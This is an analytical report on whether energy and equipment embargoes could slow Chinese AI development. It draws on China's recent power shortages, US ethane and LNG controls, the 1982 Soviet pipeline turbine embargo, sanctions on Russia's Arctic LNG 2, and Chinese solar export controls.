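The forecast fall in exports didn't happen. Chinese ethane imports averaged 325,000 barrels a day in 2025 (Bousso, 2026, *China isn’t importing any US LNG, but it’s still in the game*), compared with 227,000 in 2024 (CSIS). Bloomberg's *Iran war deepens China's dependence on US for niche gas* reported that shipments would probably reach a record 800,000 tons in April 2026, after war in the Middle East cut supplies of naphtha. Luck had expected that if China kept buying American ethane, it would design its way out of depending on it. So far it has mostly become more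 dependent. A cut-off in April 2026 would have hurt its chemical companies far more than the one in 2025 did, though the effect on data centres would still have been close to zero.

American liquefied natural gas (LNG) is a better test of a fuel embargo, since Chinese power stations do burn natural gas. China bought 4.3 million tons of American LNG in 2024. It imposed a 15% tariff in February 2025, and a year later it still hadn't imported another cargo. Chinese companies kept paying for American gas under long-term contracts but often resold it in Europe. China had in effect embargoed itself, which it would hardly have done if its power supply had depended on the gas.

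### Did the controls win back rare earths?

Supporters of the controls can argue that they worked as a bargaining tool. According to The Spokesman-Review, the White House imposed them in response to China's limits on rare earths and agreed to lift the curbs on software, ethane and jet engines only if Beijing first sped up its export approvals. The timing fits this account. In the weeks between the Geneva truce and the new controls, China hadn't promised faster approvals, or at least hadn't acted on a promise, but it agreed to them within three weeks of the first ethane letter. Its exports of rare-earth magnets to the United States also recovered sharply that summer, according to Chinese customs data.

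It is much harder to say whether the energy goods had anything to do with it. Washington offered to lift several controls at once, and the one on chip-design software probably mattered more to Beijing than those on energy goods. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, had over 70% of the Chinese market for that software, and Chinese chip designers couldn't replace it in a few months. China's new airliner also depended on the restricted jet engines. Withholding ethane was a weaker threat, because each day of the embargo cost American companies money and China could see the full tankers waiting off Texas. Nuclear parts don't appear in the published terms, so there is no sign that Beijing gave up anything for them.

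The United States also gained less than it might seem, because the London deal restored only some of what it had lost in the trade war, and only temporarily. Before April 2025, American companies could buy rare earths from China without these restrictions, and Washington thought it had already settled the matter in Geneva. Even after the London talks, China sent the United States far less yttrium than it had before its controls began. In October, China announced wider controls on rare earths, then agreed a few weeks later to suspend them in a new truce. Under that truce, China was to issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, according to Fortune (2025). US ethane exports had been unrestricted since July, so Washington had to offer something else.

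Even if the ethane rule did help as a bargaining tool, a government benefits from such a tool by giving it up, while a control meant to slow Chinese AI would have to stay in place for years. Washington could try to combine the two aims by offering to lift an energy control in return for Chinese limits on AI. Beijing would have little reason to accept unless the control was doing real damage, and it could respond with its own restrictions on rare earths while it waited.

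## China's power and fuel shortages of 2021, 2022 and 2026

The ethane rule lasted 40 days and affected a gas that China barely uses for electricity, so it is weak evidence of what a serious shortage would do. China has had three serious shortages of power or fuel since 2021. None began as a foreign attempt to weaken China, but they give some idea of who loses electricity when energy runs short and how quickly the government can respond.

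### Why power stations cut their output in 2021

China had enough power stations in 2021, but too little affordable coal. Between 2016 and 2020 the government had closed about 5,500 coal mines with a combined capacity of a billion tonnes a year, according to *How power shortages might 'accelerate' China's climate action* (You, 2021). Then demand for Chinese exports surged as the world economy recovered from Covid. China generated 10.1% more electricity from January to August than in the same months of 2020 (Rappler, 2021), but even this record output didn't meet demand.

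As coal ran short, futures contracts reached a record 1,982 yuan a tonne on 19 October, according to China's State Council. But the government let power stations charge at most 10% above a local benchmark price. A typical Chinese coal plant burns about 0.38 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour, which would have cost 0.75 yuan at the October peak. With a benchmark of 0.40 yuan, the plant could charge no more than 0.44 yuan, so it would have lost at least 0.31 yuan on every kilowatt-hour. Many plants had cheaper coal under long-term contracts, but in this example any plant that paid more than about 1,160 yuan a tonne would have lost money on fuel alone. Many generators responded by producing less.

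Other cuts resulted from government energy targets. Beijing's "dual control" policy had set each province targets for total energy use and for energy use relative to economic output. Ten provinces and regions missed their efficiency targets in the first half of the year, and some local governments tried to catch up by ordering factories to cut back. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *China's power crisis* (2021) blames both distorted electricity prices and these mixed signals from the central government.

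Foreign supply played only a small part in the shortage. China's own informal ban on Australian coal, which it began in late 2020 because of a diplomatic dispute, made the shortage somewhat worse, but imports from all countries covered less than a tenth of the coal China burned.

### Who lost power in 2021

Outages began in May 2021 and spread in September. At least 20 of China's 31 provinces rationed electricity, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's State Grid says electricity supplies have stabilised*. By one estimate, the cuts affected 44% of industrial activity (cited in You). Guangdong, the manufacturing province next to Hong Kong, rationed power on 66 days in 2021 (Caixin's *Guangdong Power Rationing Totaled 66 Days in 2021* (2022)). Officials in Guangdong and Inner Mongolia ordered aluminium smelters and other heavy users to reduce their electricity use.

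Most of the cuts affected factories, but households in the three north-eastern provinces also lost power, some for days and without warning. S&P Global reports emergency cuts in 14 cities in Liaoning, one of those provinces. Chinese officials normally protect homes, so the household cuts are evidence that the official order of priority can fail when a grid suddenly runs short.

Chip plants seem to have been disrupted less than the factories around them. In September the circuit-board maker Unimicron stopped production in Kunshan, near Shanghai, for several days to comply with local power limits. The Taiwanese chipmakers TSMC and UMC reported no disruption at their Chinese plants.

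We found no report of a large Chinese data centre shutting down for lack of power in 2021, but operators have little reason to publicise such a failure. GDS Holdings, a large data-centre operator, warned investors in its annual report for 2021 that local governments might suspend its power supply to meet their energy targets, which would force it to use backup generators at higher cost. Companies list many risks that never materialise, so the warning is evidence only that GDS didn't consider itself exempt.

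Officials put pressure on some data centres that year. Guangdong's energy bureau ordered an investigation of data centres that had never passed the required energy review, and said those that couldn't correct this in time must shut down. At the time, data centres were among the heavy electricity users that could make a province miss its targets.

### How the government ended the shortage

In October, the central government told mines to produce more coal and railways to give coal priority. That month it also let coal power sell for up to 20% above the benchmark, and removed the ceiling for the most energy-intensive industries. Prices for homes and farms stayed the same. David Fishman, the electricity specialist, told You that this was the first time China had passed fuel costs directly on to users.

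Officials also met coal producers to limit the winter price to 1,200 yuan a tonne. In the example above, the new ceiling of 0.48 yuan per kilowatt-hour would cover coal at up to about 1,260 yuan a tonne, so the plant could again pay for its fuel. Coal futures fell by more than half in three weeks, to 916 yuan on 8 November. By 6 November almost no region still had to ration power, according to *China's State Grid warns of tight supply in winter*, although some polluting factories remained under limits. State Grid, which runs most of the country's network, had rebuilt its coal stocks to 99 million tonnes, enough for 20 days.

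The response continued after the shortage ended. Chinese mines produced roughly a tenth more coal in 2022 than in 2021, and officials approved over 100 GW of new coal plants. GDS paid higher electricity prices and could recover only part of the increase from its customers. For an operator running H100s, a 20% rise in the electricity price would add about 0.7% to the cost of compute.

### The Sichuan drought of 2022

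Sichuan, in the south-west, gets about 80% of its electricity from hydropower and sends much of its output to the east coast. In the summer of 2022 a severe heatwave increased demand for air conditioning while the province's rivers ran low. By mid-August its dams could generate only about half as much as usual. This strained the national system because the heat had also increased demand in the east, as Xu and Wang (2023) describe in *A decision framework for orderly power utilization*.

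Provincial officials told factories in 19 of Sichuan's 21 cities and prefectures to stop production for six days from 15 August 2022, then extended the order to 25 August. Most factories got their power back by the end of the month, when the weather cooled and rain refilled some reservoirs. Sichuan couldn't keep all the power it normally sent east, because coastal provinces had long-term claims on the output of its largest dams.

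The order covered a wider range of industry than the 2021 cuts in many provinces. It applied to Chengdu, the provincial capital, where Texas Instruments makes chips and Intel packages and tests chips, and to towns that produce polysilicon and battery materials. It is unclear how much output the two chip companies lost, or whether any of Sichuan's data centres had to cut back. Most of China's chips are made in other provinces, so a drought in Sichuan could do only limited damage to the country's chip production.

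Sichuan later planned gas-fired plants and new power lines to neighbouring provinces to depend less on hydropower. An embargo on turbines could make gas plants harder to build, but no foreign government could stop Sichuan from importing electricity from the rest of China.

### Who loses power first

China has since rewritten its rationing rules. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, issued the *电力负荷管理办法（2023 年版）* (2023), which took effect in October 2023 and replaced rules from 2011. Grid companies must first try to increase supply and pay customers to use less. If that isn't enough, they ask users to move their consumption to other hours, then to reduce it at peak times, and only then cut them off. Each province needs a plan that could reduce demand by at least 30% of its record peak.

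The plans must protect homes, farms, hospitals, schools, banks, government offices, telecommunications, water and heating suppliers, military companies and "national key projects". They must first limit illegal construction projects, outdated or inefficient factories, and decorative lighting. Data centres and chip plants aren't on either list. An AI data centre might qualify as a national key project, or as part of a telecommunications company, but that is mostly up to local officials.

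Shenzhen, the technology centre in Guangdong, has published a detailed plan for managing power shortages. The city's Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市 2026 年电力负荷管理实施方案* divides shortages into six levels by comparing the shortfall with the city's record demand of 24 GW.

| Shortfall | Ordinary factories | Large users that run continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | Paid, voluntary cuts | Paid, voluntary cuts |
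| 5–10% | Close up to 2 days a week | Cut at least 20% on assigned days |
| 10–15% | Close up to 3 days a week | Cut at least 30% on assigned days |
| 15–20% | Close up to 4 days a week | Cut 30% on assigned days, may close for 1 day |
| 20–25% | Close 5 days a week | Cut 40% on assigned days, may close for 1 day |
| 25–30% | Close 6 days a week | Cut 40% on assigned days, may close for 1 day |

The plan doesn't mention data centres. Without special protection, they would probably be grouped with large users that run continuously. With a shortfall of 5–10%, a data centre in that group might have to cut its power by 20% on two days a week. Even if the cuts lasted all day, rather than only at peak hours, it would lose about 6% of its compute. Over 66 days, the length of Guangdong's rationing in 2021, that equals just under four days of work. At the highest level, it could lose 43%, or about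 28 days of work over the same period. Backup generators could reduce either loss.

Shenzhen's plan also adds companies at "key links" of important supply chains to the national list of protected users, which would probably cover major chip plants. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *2025 年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案* (2025) goes further by giving priority to strategic emerging industries, which in Chinese policy include advanced computing and chips.

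A separate Shanghai rule counts public data centres as important electricity users if they affect national security or the public interest. In Chaozhou, a smaller city in Guangdong, the *潮州市重要电力用户管理办法* (2019) uses almost the same wording. It isn't clear whether a private company's AI data centre would count as public under either rule.

Data centres with the right permits are therefore unlikely to be among the first users to lose power, but they don't have the national guarantee that hospitals have. In a moderate shortage, thousands of factories would have to close before a well-connected AI company lost much compute. In a sudden failure like the one in the north-east in 2021, grid operators might not have time to choose which users to cut off.

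### The Iran war and Guangdong's gas plants

The 2026 shortage is the closest of the three to a fuel embargo. War in Iran nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and cut off about a fifth of the world's LNG supply. Shipping was still obstructed in early August.

Before the war, China relied heavily on the Gulf for imported fuel but little for electricity. It got 40% to 50% of its imported crude oil and about a quarter of its LNG from the Gulf. But almost none of its electricity comes from oil, and most of its gas goes to factories and homes rather than power stations. The Gulf also supplied only around 6% of all the gas China used, because China produces more than half of its gas itself and, according to the USCC, about 40% of the gas it imports arrives over land.

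Guangdong was the main exception. It has China's largest fleet of gas-fired plants, which make up about 22% of its generating capacity, and it is far from the main coalfields. Its LNG deliveries fell by nearly 40%, according to The Straits Times' *China's factory hub faces gas price shock as Iran war tightens supply* (2026), and the war suspended a ten-year contract between a local power company and Qatar. Spot electricity prices peaked at nearly 680 yuan per megawatt-hour on 14 April. They averaged 509 yuan that month, almost double the February level (The Business Times' *China's manufacturing heartland tested by Iran war energy shock*).

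Gas plants can push up the price of all the electricity on a spot market, because every generator receives the price of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand. In Guangdong, that is often a gas plant. Prices rose partly because of the war, but also because spring was unusually warm, factories used more power and some coal plants had closed for maintenance.

The rise in spot prices from February to April had little effect on most large users, because Guangdong's industrial customers had bought about 80% of their electricity in advance at much lower prices. For a data centre that bought all its electricity on the spot market, the rise would have added about 4 cents to the cost of running an H100 for an hour, or 1.5% of its rental price. At that extra cost, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would fall about three days behind, or less than a day if it bought 80% of its power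 on an annual contract. But if high prices had lasted, they would have raised prices in the next year's contracts too.

Guangdong's government limited gas use, told power companies to stockpile coal and sped up work on nuclear plants. One new reactor started on 20 April. There are no known reports of data centres losing power, and their fast growth contributed to a 7.6% rise in the province's electricity consumption in the first quarter.

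### Coal fills the gap

Nationally, coal could easily replace the lost gas power. S&P Global forecasts that Chinese gas plants will generate 300 TWh in 2026, 12% less than the year before (The Straits Times' *China's coal power on the rise again in 2026, reversing first-in-a-decade decline* (2026)). The drop of about 41 TWh equals 0.4% of China's total generation in 2025. Forecasters expect coal plants to generate 80 to 106 TWh more, which would cover the drop and leave about 40 to 65 TWh for rising demand.

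Coal mines produced 1% less in April than a year earlier, and coal prices had risen 23% since January, according to The Straits Times' *China burns more fossil fuels for power as coal production slips* (2026). Wind farms generated 5% less because the weather was calm. In 2021, a similar combination of rising demand and expensive fuel led to blackouts. In 2026, power companies had large coal stocks and a reason to keep generating, because they could charge more when fuel became expensive. The 2021 price reform is probably part of the reason they kept generating.

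China also left some wind and solar power unused during the crisis, which the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air blamed on inflexible management of coal plants and grids (Bela, 2026, *Many wind and solar plants in China strangled amid global energy crisis*). Ma (2026), in *China's power exports to Asean surge 40% in first half of 2026*, reports that China sold more electricity to South-East Asia in the same months. These exports are a tiny share of Chinese output and come mostly from border provinces, but China would probably have cut them if it had a severe national shortage.

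Japan, which gets about 30% of its electricity from LNG, had more trouble. Its average wholesale price rose by about 30% in the second quarter, to $90 per megawatt-hour, and the IEA expected $105 in the second half of the year (Xinhua's *霍尔木兹海峡航运受阻致日本二季度电价同比涨30%* (2026)). Prices in Guangdong rose by a larger percentage but from a lower level, and its April average of about $74 was below Japan's. A fuel embargo could therefore badly hurt one Chinese province while barely affecting the rest of the country. The damage to AI development would depend on how many data centres were in that province and whether their work could move elsewhere.

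### How an embargo would differ

The shortages of 2021 and 2022 ended within months because their causes went away. In 2021 the government could change its own price rules and open more mines, and in 2022 the drought in Sichuan eventually ended. An embargo would last as long as the countries imposing it wanted, and they could start it during a drought or a cold winter, when China had less power to spare.

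A lasting embargo would also give China time to adapt. After 2021, China raised coal output by a tenth in only about a year, and new coal plants take a few years to build. A fuel embargo would therefore do the most damage early, before much compute had been lost.

A refusal to sell fuel would also be easier to get around than the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which kept Gulf gas from almost everyone. If the United States stopped selling LNG to China, that gas would go to other buyers, who would then need less from the suppliers that still sold to China. Only a naval blockade could stop most seaborne fuel from reaching China, and that would be an act of war.

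Chinese officials would also treat a deliberate embargo differently from a drought. If they knew it was meant to slow AI, they would have a strong reason to protect data centres at the expense of other users. Shenzhen, for example, could add AI data centres to its list of protected users when it next revises its plan.

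## Energy-equipment embargoes on the Soviet Union and Russia

The United States withheld energy equipment from the Soviet Union in 1981 over Poland, and Western governments have withheld it from Russia since 2014 over Ukraine. These embargoes were intentional, whereas none of China's recent shortages began as a deliberate attack. Although neither embargo concerned AI, both show how long an embargo can delay a large energy project and who sells the equipment instead.

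### The Siberian pipeline

In 1981 the Soviet Union was preparing to build a 4,650 km pipeline from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to its western border, so it could sell more gas to Western Europe. Gas loses pressure as it flows through a pipe, so the plans included 41 compressor stations, about one every 110 km. Gas turbines at each station would burn some of the gas to drive the compressors that pushed the rest along.

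AEG-Kanis of West Germany, John Brown of Britain and Nuovo Pignone of Italy had contracts to build the turbines. General Electric (GE) designed the turbines and supplied their rotors, the spinning shafts and blades inside them. Multinational Monitor (1982) puts GE's contract at $175 million. Time's *East-West* puts the cost of the whole pipeline at $18 billion, so withholding parts worth about 1% of the project could delay nearly all of its compressor stations.

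Poland's Communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981, and President Reagan blamed Moscow. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing (1982), he banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union from 30 December, which stopped GE from exporting the rotors.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, had just warned that such bans rarely work. For *Technology and Soviet Energy Availability*, published in November 1981, the OTA looked for oil and gas equipment that only the United States could supply and found very little. Apart from advanced computers, the Soviet Union wasn't buying these few items, was learning to make them or could manage without them. Its most important energy-related import was large-diameter pipe, which the United States didn't produce. The chapter *Soviet Energy Availability and U.S. Policy* adds that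 Washington had tried economic warfare after the Second World War and given it up, partly because its allies wouldn't join in.

GE had sold the French company Alsthom-Atlantique the right to make even the rotors, along with all the necessary drawings, and the Soviet Union had ordered 40 sets from Alsthom in November 1981. The Soviet Union replaced other American equipment more easily. When the ban stopped Caterpillar from selling pipelaying machines, for example, it bought them from Komatsu of Japan.

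### The allies refuse

On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made American designs under licence. The European licensees had agreed to follow US export rules when they sold the technology or its products to other countries, according to a second briefing by the Congressional Research Service. Alsthom argued that its agreement covered only the technology, and that the US government couldn't apply a new rule to an existing contract.

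In a then-secret assessment, *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), the US Central Intelligence Agency judged that most of the companies would probably have obeyed the US embargo if their governments had stayed out. John Brown had the hardest choice. Breaking the Soviet contract would cost it about $250 million and bankrupt its turbine subsidiary. Fulfilling it could bring American penalties that might also bankrupt the subsidiary, which bought all its turbine components from GE.

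France and Britain ordered their companies to honour the contracts. West Germany said it had no power to order AEG-Kanis either way, but made clear that it wanted the turbines delivered. Italy hesitated for some weeks. European governments wanted the gas to replace some of their oil from the Middle East, and the orders provided jobs at a time of very high unemployment. They also thought Washington had no right to make rules for companies on their territory. Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before, and Riddle, a website that covers Russian politics, argues that this unwillingness to bear costs at home made the pipeline sanctions less credible.

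In August 1982 the French freighter Borodine left Le Havre for Riga with three compressors. As it sailed, Washington barred exports of American goods to the two companies that had made the compressors (*Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, a newspaper report from the time). Two weeks later a Soviet ship left Glasgow with six John Brown turbines, whose rotors GE had supplied before the ban (*British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1982). Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He announced that in return the allies would study tighter controls on trade with the Soviet bloc, though France said it was not a party to the agreement.

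An earlier pipe embargo had gone better for the United States, which persuaded NATO in 1962 to recommend a stop to sales of large-diameter pipe to the Soviet Union. The Soviets needed the pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany made its steel companies break their contracts, but Britain refused to take part. The Soviets learned to make more of the pipe themselves, and the pipeline opened about a year late. Bruce Jentleson's *Pipeline Politics* (1986) is a history of these disputes over Soviet energy trade.

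### How much time the Soviet Union lost

A pipeline can deliver most of its gas with far fewer turbines than its full design requires. As a rule of thumb, the power needed to move gas rises with the cube of the flow:

power needed / full power = (flow / full flow)³

At 85% of full flow, the pipeline would have needed 0.85³, or about 61%, of the power. The designers had also included a spare turbine for every two in normal use, so only 80 of the 120 large turbines had to run at full flow, and about 49 would have been enough for 85%. The CIA counted 20 sets of GE rotors already in Europe, and Alsthom could make the 40 that the Soviets had ordered, for a total of 60. With no spares, the pipeline would have stopped or slowed whenever a turbine broke down. But 85% of capacity was more than European buyers were likely to want in the late 1980s.

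The CIA expected a delay of about a year. It forecast that the new line, using a mix of Soviet and European equipment, would start operating in late 1985 and approach full volume in 1987. If deliveries fell behind, the Soviet Union could lose roughly $1.5 billion a year in foreign earnings for a year or two. The CIA thought the Soviet Union could probably avoid any such loss, because existing pipelines had spare capacity for at least 6 billion cubic metres a year.

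Maurice Ernst, the CIA's senior economics analyst, had doubted from the start that anyone could predict the delay precisely. In *Some Perspectives on the Pipeline* (1982), he pointed out that the Soviet Union was building more long-distance gas pipelines than the rest of the world combined, so if it ran short of turbines for this pipeline, it could take them from another.

The embargo probably delayed the pipeline by a year at most, though it is hard to say exactly how late the pipeline was. Radio Moscow reported in January 1984 that Siberian gas had reached France (The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*), but that gas could have travelled much of the way through older pipelines. The compressor stations were due to be finished in June 1984. Oil & Gas Journal's *Gazprom's Yamal-Europe gas pipeline project nears start-up* says the line started up in 1985, which would make it six to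 eighteen months late, and calls the embargo "largely fruitless". Some of the delay was probably due to ordinary construction problems, and Time reported on a fire at Urengoy that may have held up the project.

### The turbines the Soviets built instead

The embargo also pushed the Soviet Union to build better turbines. The country had imported nearly 300 pipeline turbines in the 1970s, and its own programme for large models had made little progress. The CIA's *USSR: Turbines for Natural Gas Pipelines* (1984) attributes the slow progress partly to the imports, because the gas ministry could buy good foreign turbines and so had little reason to push for domestic ones.

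After the embargo, the Soviet leadership made turbines a national priority. Factories had planned to build 14 units of a new 25 MW model between 1981 and 1985, but now planned to build 14 in 1983 alone. An aircraft engine plant in Kazan converted retired airliner engines to drive pipeline compressors. The CIA estimated that annual production of pipeline turbines rose from about 1,000 MW in 1981 to 2,100 MW in 1983, enough to meet nearly all of the country's needs for the rest of the decade. The embargo wasn't the only cause, since engineers had begun adapting the airliner engine in about 1979.

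European manufacturers lost business as a result. They had hoped to equip five more Soviet pipelines, but the Soviets decided to build the compressor stations themselves, according to a June 1982 newspaper report, *Soviets Said to Dash West's Hope for Massive Deal*.

Earlier Soviet turbines had turned about 24% of their fuel's energy into useful work, compared with 27% to 29% for American ones, and the CIA expected the new Soviet models to break down often. The Soviet Union still preferred Western turbines when it could get them. Of the 120 it had ordered, it planned to install 99 on the export pipeline and the rest on domestic lines, and it ordered 34 more from Nuovo Pignone.

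Soviet gas production kept growing, and by 1986 the CIA thought this growth could continue largely with domestic equipment. In *Soviet Needs for Western Petroleum Technology and Equipment* (1986), the agency saw a greater need for Western help with offshore drilling and with gas fields high in corrosive hydrogen sulphide. The effects of an embargo on equipment for those projects might have lasted longer, because Soviet factories made no adequate substitute.

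### Sanctions on Russia after 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union restricted sales of equipment for deep-water, Arctic offshore and shale oil. That September, ExxonMobil and the Russian company Rosneft found oil in the Kara Sea, but Exxon had to leave within weeks. Rosneft did not drill there again for about six years. The sanctions affected existing oilfields much less, and Russian oil production reached a post-Soviet record in 2019.

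Low oil prices make it hard to isolate the effect of the sanctions. The price fell from $115 a barrel in June 2014 to $60 in December. *Inducing New Bilateral Oil Interdependencies*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, argues that the fall did about as much economic damage as the sanctions. The rouble also lost around 60% of its value against the dollar, which made domestic oil equipment cheaper relative to imports.

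The 2014 restrictions mostly did not apply to natural gas, so the Russian company Novatek could use Western equipment for Yamal LNG, a plant that liquefies gas for shipping. American sanctions had made it hard to borrow from Western banks, so Chinese state banks lent about $12 billion. The plant opened in December 2017.

Equipment sometimes reached places it was banned from. Siemens sold four gas turbines, each weighing nearly 200 tonnes, to a Russian state company, supposedly for a power station in southern Russia. In 2017 they were found in Crimea, where EU sanctions prohibited such sales. Siemens sued to get them back and lost. The two power stations that use them reached full output in 2019, more than a year later than first planned. A buyer in a country that can still import turbines legally could similarly send them on to China, although the manufacturer would probably find out when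 the turbines needed servicing.

### Arctic LNG 2

Novatek's next plant, Arctic LNG 2, was to have three production units, called trains, each able to make 6.6 million tonnes of LNG a year. They were due to start in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Novatek had ordered about 20 turbines from the American company Baker Hughes, which by then owned the former Nuovo Pignone business in Florence. Some would drive the compressors that cool the gas, and others would generate electricity for the plant.

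After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned sales of LNG equipment, and Western contractors left the project. Baker Hughes had delivered only a handful of the turbines. Novatek reportedly used them for the first train's compressors and bought Chinese turbines from Harbin Guanghan to generate electricity. These produce roughly 30 MW each, less than half as much as the Baker Hughes model, so Novatek had to change its designs and use more turbines.

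The first train still began producing LNG in December 2023, so the missing turbines barely delayed it. Novatek had more trouble selling the LNG, because the United States had put sanctions on the project itself in November 2023. The sanctions deterred buyers and left Novatek short of the icebreaking tankers it needed. Novatek loaded its first cargo in August 2024, found no buyer and stopped production that October.

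In August 2025, 20 months after production began, a tanker finally delivered a cargo to Beihai, in southern China. If the plant's first production line had run at full capacity throughout those 20 months, it would have made 11 million tonnes of LNG, worth about $5.5 billion at $500 a tonne. A new plant takes months to reach full output, so the real loss was probably smaller.

About twenty more cargoes reached China by the end of the year. Novatek reportedly cut its price by 30% to 40% to attract buyers, so the sanctions on Russia led to cheaper gas for Chinese companies. The second train also started in 2025, about a year late, and Novatek postponed the third to 2028.

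Chinese companies limited their help to Russia. Wison New Energies, a Chinese builder of prefabricated sections for LNG plants, announced in June 2024 that it would stop all its Russian work. It wanted to keep its Western customers, just as John Brown had needed to keep GE. Sending the cargoes to only one Chinese terminal also limited how many companies were exposed to American penalties. Britain sanctioned the Beihai terminal in October 2025, but deliveries continued.

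### Comparing the conditions

The last column of the table shows how a ban on large gas turbines for China would compare.

| | Soviet pipeline, 1981–82 | Arctic LNG 2, since 2022 | Large gas turbines for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other suppliers | One French company could make the rotors | Harbin Guanghan, with smaller turbines | Ansaldo, if it kept working with Shanghai Electric |
| Allied agreement | Refused | Broad agreement on LNG equipment | Would need at least the US, Germany and Japan |
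| Target's own production | Smaller, less efficient turbines | Little experience with large LNG equipment | Smaller turbines and a 300 MW prototype |
| Help from a third country | Japan sold pipelaying machines | China sold turbines and bought the gas | No obvious source of the largest turbines |
| Delay | Probably a year at most | 20 months to the first known sale | Unknown |

Allied agreement clearly made a difference. In 1982, when the allies disagreed, the European companies delivered their turbines, but in 2022 most of Baker Hughes' turbines never arrived. Even so, being unable to sell the LNG delayed Russia more than the lack of turbines did. A Chinese power station doesn't depend on shipping or foreign buyers in the same way, because it can sell electricity to the local grid without US approval.

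A country that stays out of an embargo can also make it much less effective. China, which did not join the sanctions, had its own manufacturers of turbines and LNG equipment, and enough demand to take the plant's output at a discount.

### Was the delay worth it?

Defenders of these measures say critics are wrong to judge a control by whether it stops a project, since making the project late and more expensive also leaves the rival worse off. Some of Reagan's admirers go further and credit the pipeline embargo with helping to bring down the Soviet economy.

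The Soviet Union built more pipeline turbines by taking factory capacity away from turbines for power stations and chemical plants. It also gave pipeline work to suppliers of its nuclear industry, which was already behind schedule. The CIA thought that in the worst case, with no Western compressors and a rush to finish the export line, the Soviet Union could lose 30 billion cubic metres of gas production in 1985. That was about 5% of planned gas output, but less than 2% of planned total energy production.

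Defenders of the embargo also point out that the Soviets had discussed building two export pipelines but built only one. Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR got Europe hooked on its gas* lists this among the embargo's results but gives no evidence that the embargo was the reason. European demand for gas had also weakened by 1982. Either way, the embargo, which delayed a pipeline by a year, cost the Soviet Union far less in foreign earnings than the collapse in oil prices in 1986.

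The case for the Arctic LNG 2 sanctions is stronger. A senior American official told Congress in 2023 that the aim was to kill the project. The sanctions did not stop it, but they delayed sales and lowered prices during a war, when Russia needed the money. Those losses matter even if the plant eventually runs at full capacity. In December 2025 Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said the country's target of exporting 100 million tonnes of LNG a year would be delayed by several years.

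Applying the same argument to China requires another step, because the aim would be to slow AI rather than reduce export earnings. Delaying an export project costs its owner money almost immediately, but delaying a Chinese power station would reduce AI developers' compute only if other power stations couldn't supply their data centres.

Arctic LNG 2 waited 20 months for its first known sale. Even if an embargo delayed every new gas plant in China by that long, the country's other thermal plants could make up the lost electricity by running about 27 more hours a year.

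### What is different about China

China would get less outside help than Russia did, because China was the country that helped Russia. If Western and Japanese manufacturers stopped selling China a machine that its factories couldn't make, no other large industrial economy would be ready to supply it. Russia could offer fuel, but it has struggled to build its own large turbines. An embargo with full allied support could therefore deny China a particular machine for longer than the sanctions denied Russia its turbines.

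But China also needs much less foreign help than the Soviet Union or Russia did, because it makes most of its own energy equipment. The Soviet Union depended on foreign factories for its most important pipeline equipment, and Russia had little experience building large LNG plants. An embargo on one type of power plant would also push China to build other types.

An embargo today would probably come years before electricity limited AI across China, which could give China time to make the equipment itself. The Soviet Union needed only two years to double its production of pipeline turbines. A government that wanted an embargo to slow Chinese AI would do better to wait until China had plenty of chips but too little power to run them. By then, though, Chinese factories might already be making the parts they now have to buy abroad.

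## China's own export controls on solar technology

China has considered restricting exports of solar technology since 2022. Its latest proposal, from October 2026, would ban some exports and require licences for others. When Western companies stopped supplying Russia with turbines, it could buy Chinese ones. A country that lost access to Chinese solar machinery would have fewer alternative suppliers, because the ten largest makers are all Chinese.

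### The draft of December 2022

China keeps a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. In a notice dated 30 December 2022, the Ministry of Commerce proposed a revised catalogue and invited comments until 28 January. The revision would have restricted methods for making large wafers, which lower the cost of solar power, and "black silicon", whose roughened surface reflects less light.

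TBS News' *China bans core solar panel technologies' export* describes a proposal to put the technologies in the restricted category, which would have required export licences. Its headline, like some other accounts, treats the proposal as a ban that China went on to impose.

The solar restrictions never took effect. In February 2023, the ministry's spokeswoman said it had received comments on the solar entries and would study them (Zhong, 2023, *China revising prohibited and restricted export technologies*). The final catalogue came out on 21 December 2023, and Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* confirms that it contained neither the large-wafer nor the black-silicon entry. In *因时而变* (2024), the Chinese law firm Han Kun calls the shorter list good news for solar companies expanding abroad.

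Bai Chong'en, an economist at Tsinghua University and a member of China's national political advisory body, criticized the draft. He warned that the restrictions would help foreign wafer makers replace Chinese ones, according to Chinascope's *China to Limit the Export of Solar Technology; Experts Express Concern*.

### Batteries, India and the talks of 2026

In July 2025 the government extended its export controls to technology for making battery cathodes, the only new entry in that year's revision of its control catalog (Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025)). In October it announced controls on a much wider range of lithium battery technologies, materials and manufacturing equipment, due to start on 8 November (pv magazine's *China imposes new export controls on lithium ion battery tech* (2025)). China suspended the October controls before they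 took effect, as part of that autumn's truce with the United States.

Indian companies were having trouble buying Chinese solar machines that no published rule restricted. Mukherjee, in *How China's export curbs are hurting Indian manufacturing growth*, described reports in January 2025 that China had nearly stopped selling India important manufacturing equipment, including machines for solar factories. Industry sources gave Reuters a similar account in July 2026, in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted as *India's solar push idles factories unable to shake reliance on China* (2026). They spoke anonymously, some for fear of Chinese reprisals, and the ministry didn't comment. China probably did restrict some sales informally, but nobody outside the government knows how many.

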